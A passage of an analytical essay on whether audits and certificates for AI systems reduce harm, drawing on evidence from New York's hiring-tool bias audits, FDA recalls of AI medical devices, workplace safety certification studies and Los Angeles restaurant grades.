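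Human oversight gave employers a reason to skip audits. In *NYC AI Audit Law*, lawyers told ION Analytics that several clients had put their audits aside after the city published its final definition, because people were sufficiently involved in the clients' decisions. A supermarket in New York could make the same claim, and nobody would check whether its recruiters spend 24 seconds or an hour on each application.

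The audits that did appear were of uneven quality. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 they could find. In 53% of them, at least one group's selection rate was below four-fifths of the comparison group's, so the audits did reveal some possible discrimination. But some auditors tested tools on made-up data, and at least one audit used scores from a random-number generator. One auditor passed tools even when the sex or race of most applicants was unknown, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published case of it failing a tool.

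Missing data can change an audit's result. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, a ratio of 0.8, and another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women, the ratio could be as low as 0.67, if the tool rejected them all (so that 40 of 120 women advanced), or as high as 1, if they all advanced. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. That case is unlikely, since the missing applicants will seldom all belong to one group. Under the milder assumption that they resemble the known applicants, the share was 28%.

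The city did little to enforce the law. New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed its enforcement up to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), city officials had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same material. Three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline did not reach the responsible department, so the low number of complaints is weak evidence of how employers behave.

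The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the city accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a way to look for violations without waiting for complaints. Timko and Schmidt work for a consultancy that sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

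The law led some employers to stop using AI hiring tools altogether, as Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports. Whether applicants gained depends on how the tools compared with the recruiters who replaced them, and the law does not require anyone to audit recruiters.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medical devices have better records, because manufacturers must report many faults and the US Food and Drug Administration publishes recalls, which range from software corrections to removal of the product. Every device in the studies that use these records had the agency's authorisation, so the studies can't show whether authorisation itself prevents harm, only whether devices that were tested more beforehand caused fewer problems later.

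Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the 950 AI devices examined in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025). The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and period of clearance. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared by the same route.

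A later analysis makes the link look weaker. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied 903 devices with 43 recalls. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. But recall rates also differed by device type, at 12.1% for devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% for standalone software. After adjusting for such differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device with no earlier safety reports had a 4.9% chance of being recalled within a year if it lacked a clinical study and a 3.7% chance if it had one. Both estimates are so uncertain that the true difference could be zero.

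Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm, since a company that never looks for faults has nothing to recall. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in the study by Lee and colleagues but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. The companies' products may also have more users to notice faults.

Reports of problems with how people used a device were among the clearest warning signs. Manufacturers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with such reports. Testing the software alone would miss many of these problems, which supports testing a device together with the people who will use it.

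Almost nobody has studied whether the devices improve patients' health. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 authorised AI devices to a registered trial, and only three to a trial of outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital. They found the trials partly through links in the agency's documents, so they may have missed some that began after clearance. Even if they missed nine out of ten, the great majority of devices would have no trial of patient outcomes.

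### Workplace safety certificates

The closest parallel to an AI management-system certificate is a certificate for OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety management standard that ISO 45001 has since replaced. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management-system standard, OHSAS 18001 required procedures but set no limit on the number of accidents.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certifiers' records with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics for 1995 to 2016. The records came from ten certification bodies and covered just over 1,300 certifications, according to *The Future in Focus*, a podcast by the certifier LRQA. Viswanathan and colleagues found that workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones, and that certification then reduced injuries and illnesses by an estimated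 20%.

Canadian provinces have a similar certificate, the Certificate of Recognition. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Occupational Health and Safety Management System Certification Program* (McLeod and Macpherson, 2024) studied it in Alberta, and *Does having a certified occupational health and safety management system lead to...* (Macpherson and McLeod, 2026) studied it in Ontario.

| Certificate | Firms studied | Result for certified firms |
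|---|---|---|
| OHSAS 18001, United States | About 1,300 certifications in the records | 20% fewer injuries and illnesses |
| Certificate of Recognition, Alberta | 14,377 certified, 11,338 not | 14% fewer injuries that cost working time |
| Certificate of Recognition, Ontario | 346 certified, 310 not | 28% fewer injuries that cost working time, but no effect outside construction |
| ISO 45001, South Korea | Matched pairs from a 2021 survey | No significant difference in injuries or deaths |
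| ISO 9001 (quality management), California | Nearly 1,000 | Slightly lower injury rates, no fall in total injury costs |

The Korean result comes from *The consequences of ISO 45001* (Joo and Baek, 2023), which points out that the certificate does not require a workplace to achieve any safety result. The study is weaker evidence than the North American ones because it compares workplaces at a single point in time. If dangerous workplaces were more eager to get certified, an improvement due to certification would not show in that comparison.

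*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) examines ISO 9001, a certificate that does not cover safety. Certified companies were more likely to survive, and their sales and payrolls grew faster, but workers' safety hardly changed. Management certificates seem to help mainly with what they cover, so a general certificate for well-run AI work may do little to reduce bias.

The Canadian results leave some doubt about whether certified firms became safer. In Ontario, Macpherson and McLeod found no reduction in injuries that required no time off work, and one might expect safer firms to have fewer of these too. Perhaps the firms' procedures mainly prevent serious accidents. Another possibility is that employers reduced lost time without preventing accidents, for example by giving an injured roofer a desk job. The American study counts against the second explanation, because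 injuries that led to a job transfer or restricted duties fell by 24%.

Firms that seek certification may also still differ from other firms in ways that studies don't measure, as Macpherson and McLeod acknowledge for construction firms. In British Columbia, certified employers get a 10% rebate on the basic premium for workers' compensation insurance, which attracts firms already close to passing. In *Study finds COR employers have lower rates of serious injuries*, a researcher who studied that province told the Institute for Work & Health that the audit was good at identifying safer firms, but that only a different kind of study could show whether it made them safer.

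### Restaurant grades

Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in their windows in 1998. In *The Effects of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital cases of foodborne illness fell by about 20%. The fall in hospital cases persuaded many policymakers that simple public labels work.

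*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that the fall in illness attributed to grading did not hold up with better data and methods. An earlier version of the paper, *The False Promise of Simple Information Disclosure*, used more than five times as much hospital data. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck southern California before grading began, so illness there would have fallen as the outbreak ended, even without grading.

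Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply. The fall in illness in Los Angeles was still pronounced when they compared the county with central and northern California, but it was not significant against the rest of southern California. A regional outbreak would explain this pattern. It could also be explained if restaurants in neighbouring counties had become cleaner too, but there is less reason to believe this without direct evidence. The claim that grades reduced illness is therefore doubtful.

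The Transparency Policy Project, which studies disclosure rules, reports that the share of restaurants with an A grade rose from 58% to 83% by 2003. So a grading scheme can lead to better scores, and to customers paying attention to them, without a clear improvement in health.

### What would have to carry over to AI?

Surprise checks and real penalties seem to help. The Gujarat experiment had both, and the best evidence from workplaces comes from government inspections. California's safety regulator chose some workplaces to inspect at random, so selection can't explain the results. Levine, Toffel and a colleague found about 9% fewer injuries at the inspected workplaces, and ISHN's *Workplace safety inspections save lives, don’t destroy jobs* reports that they found no sign that the inspections hurt sales, employment or company survival. However, these inspectors could impose fines and were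 not certifiers hired by the company.

But the Los Angeles inspections were also unannounced, and their effect on health is in doubt, while safety certificates seem to work even though firms know about the audits in advance. A likely reason is that employers see workplace injuries and pay for many of them through insurance premiums, lost work and the cost of replacing staff. Employers therefore already have reason to prevent injuries, and a certificate gives them a method for doing so.

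| Scheme | Who can count the harm | Outside checks | Cost of a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OHSAS 18001 | Employers, insurers and the government | Planned audits | Injury costs, loss of the certificate |
| Los Angeles grades | Hospitals, though they seldom know which restaurant was responsible | Two or three surprise inspections a year | A poor grade in the window |
| US clearance of AI medical devices | Hospitals and manufacturers, in part | Review before sale, fault reports afterwards | A recall |
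| New York's bias audits | Nobody counts unfair rejections | An auditor whom the employer hires | Fines of up to $1,500 a day, seldom enforced |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Depends on what the company measures | Planned audits | Loss of the certificate |
| EU rules for the ranking tool | The provider, if it looks | Authorities can demand documents | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |

The ranking tool does badly on the first count, because wrongful rejections stay hidden and cost the supermarket little. AI that controls warehouse robots is a better candidate for a management certificate, because a collision is obvious and the company has to pay for it. A certification scheme for hiring tools would have to add a way to detect wrongful rejections, for example by regularly repeating the career-break test.

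### Costs

Certification also has costs, which fall unevenly. Suppose fees and staff time cost every company €50,000 a year, and certification prevents one wrongful rejection for every 1,000 applicants. A company whose tool scores a million applicants a year then pays €50 for each wrongful rejection prevented, while a company that scores 10,000 pays €5,000.

Small firms may also benefit less from certification. The Institute for Work & Health's *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates* reports no reduction in injury rates among Alberta employers with ten or fewer workers, who follow a simplified version of the scheme. Simplifying the requirements for small AI companies would save them money, but it might remove the requirements that reduce harm.

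Delays in certification can also harm people. In the Swedish screening trial, AI helped radiologists find 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. If a certifier's backlog delayed a similar system by six months in a region that screens 100,000 women a year, radiologists would miss about 70 cancers that AI could have helped them find at that screening, although some of those might never have caused harm. The delay would be worthwhile if the same check kept out a system as poor as the American sepsis model. Comparing the harm from delay with the harm prevented requires knowing how often certifiers stop bad systems and how long they delay good ones.

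Public enforcement also costs money. Los Angeles County needed about 75,000 restaurant inspections in 2003. People who relax because a system has a certificate may also miss more of its errors, as the lower vigilance in the bacteria experiment suggests. None of the AI studies above measured how large this effect is in ordinary work.

### Is it too early to judge?

Defenders of AI certification can fairly reply that the schemes are too new to have produced results, so the lack of evidence so far does not show that they fail. ISO/IEC published its AI management standard only in December 2023, and the EU's rules for recruitment software do not apply yet. The OHSAS 18001 study, published in 2024, drew on two decades of injury records.

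Newness only partly explains the lack of evidence. New York's law has been in force for more than three years, and researchers still can't tell whether it works, because it created no central collection of audits and no record of which employers use the tools. Waiting longer will not fill those gaps, but New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) takes a step towards filling them by ordering a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

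The EU's rules could allow a better study. Tools first sold before December 2027 can stay on the market without an assessment, so researchers could compare them with newer ones. That comparison would be biased if makers of doubtful tools hurried to sell them before the deadline. A voluntary scheme could avoid this problem. If 40 makers applied and the certifier could assess only 20 in the first year, it could choose those 20 by lot. Researchers would send the same pairs of CVs to all 40 tools before the assessments and again a year later, using the 20 tools still waiting to measure how much tools improve without a certificate.
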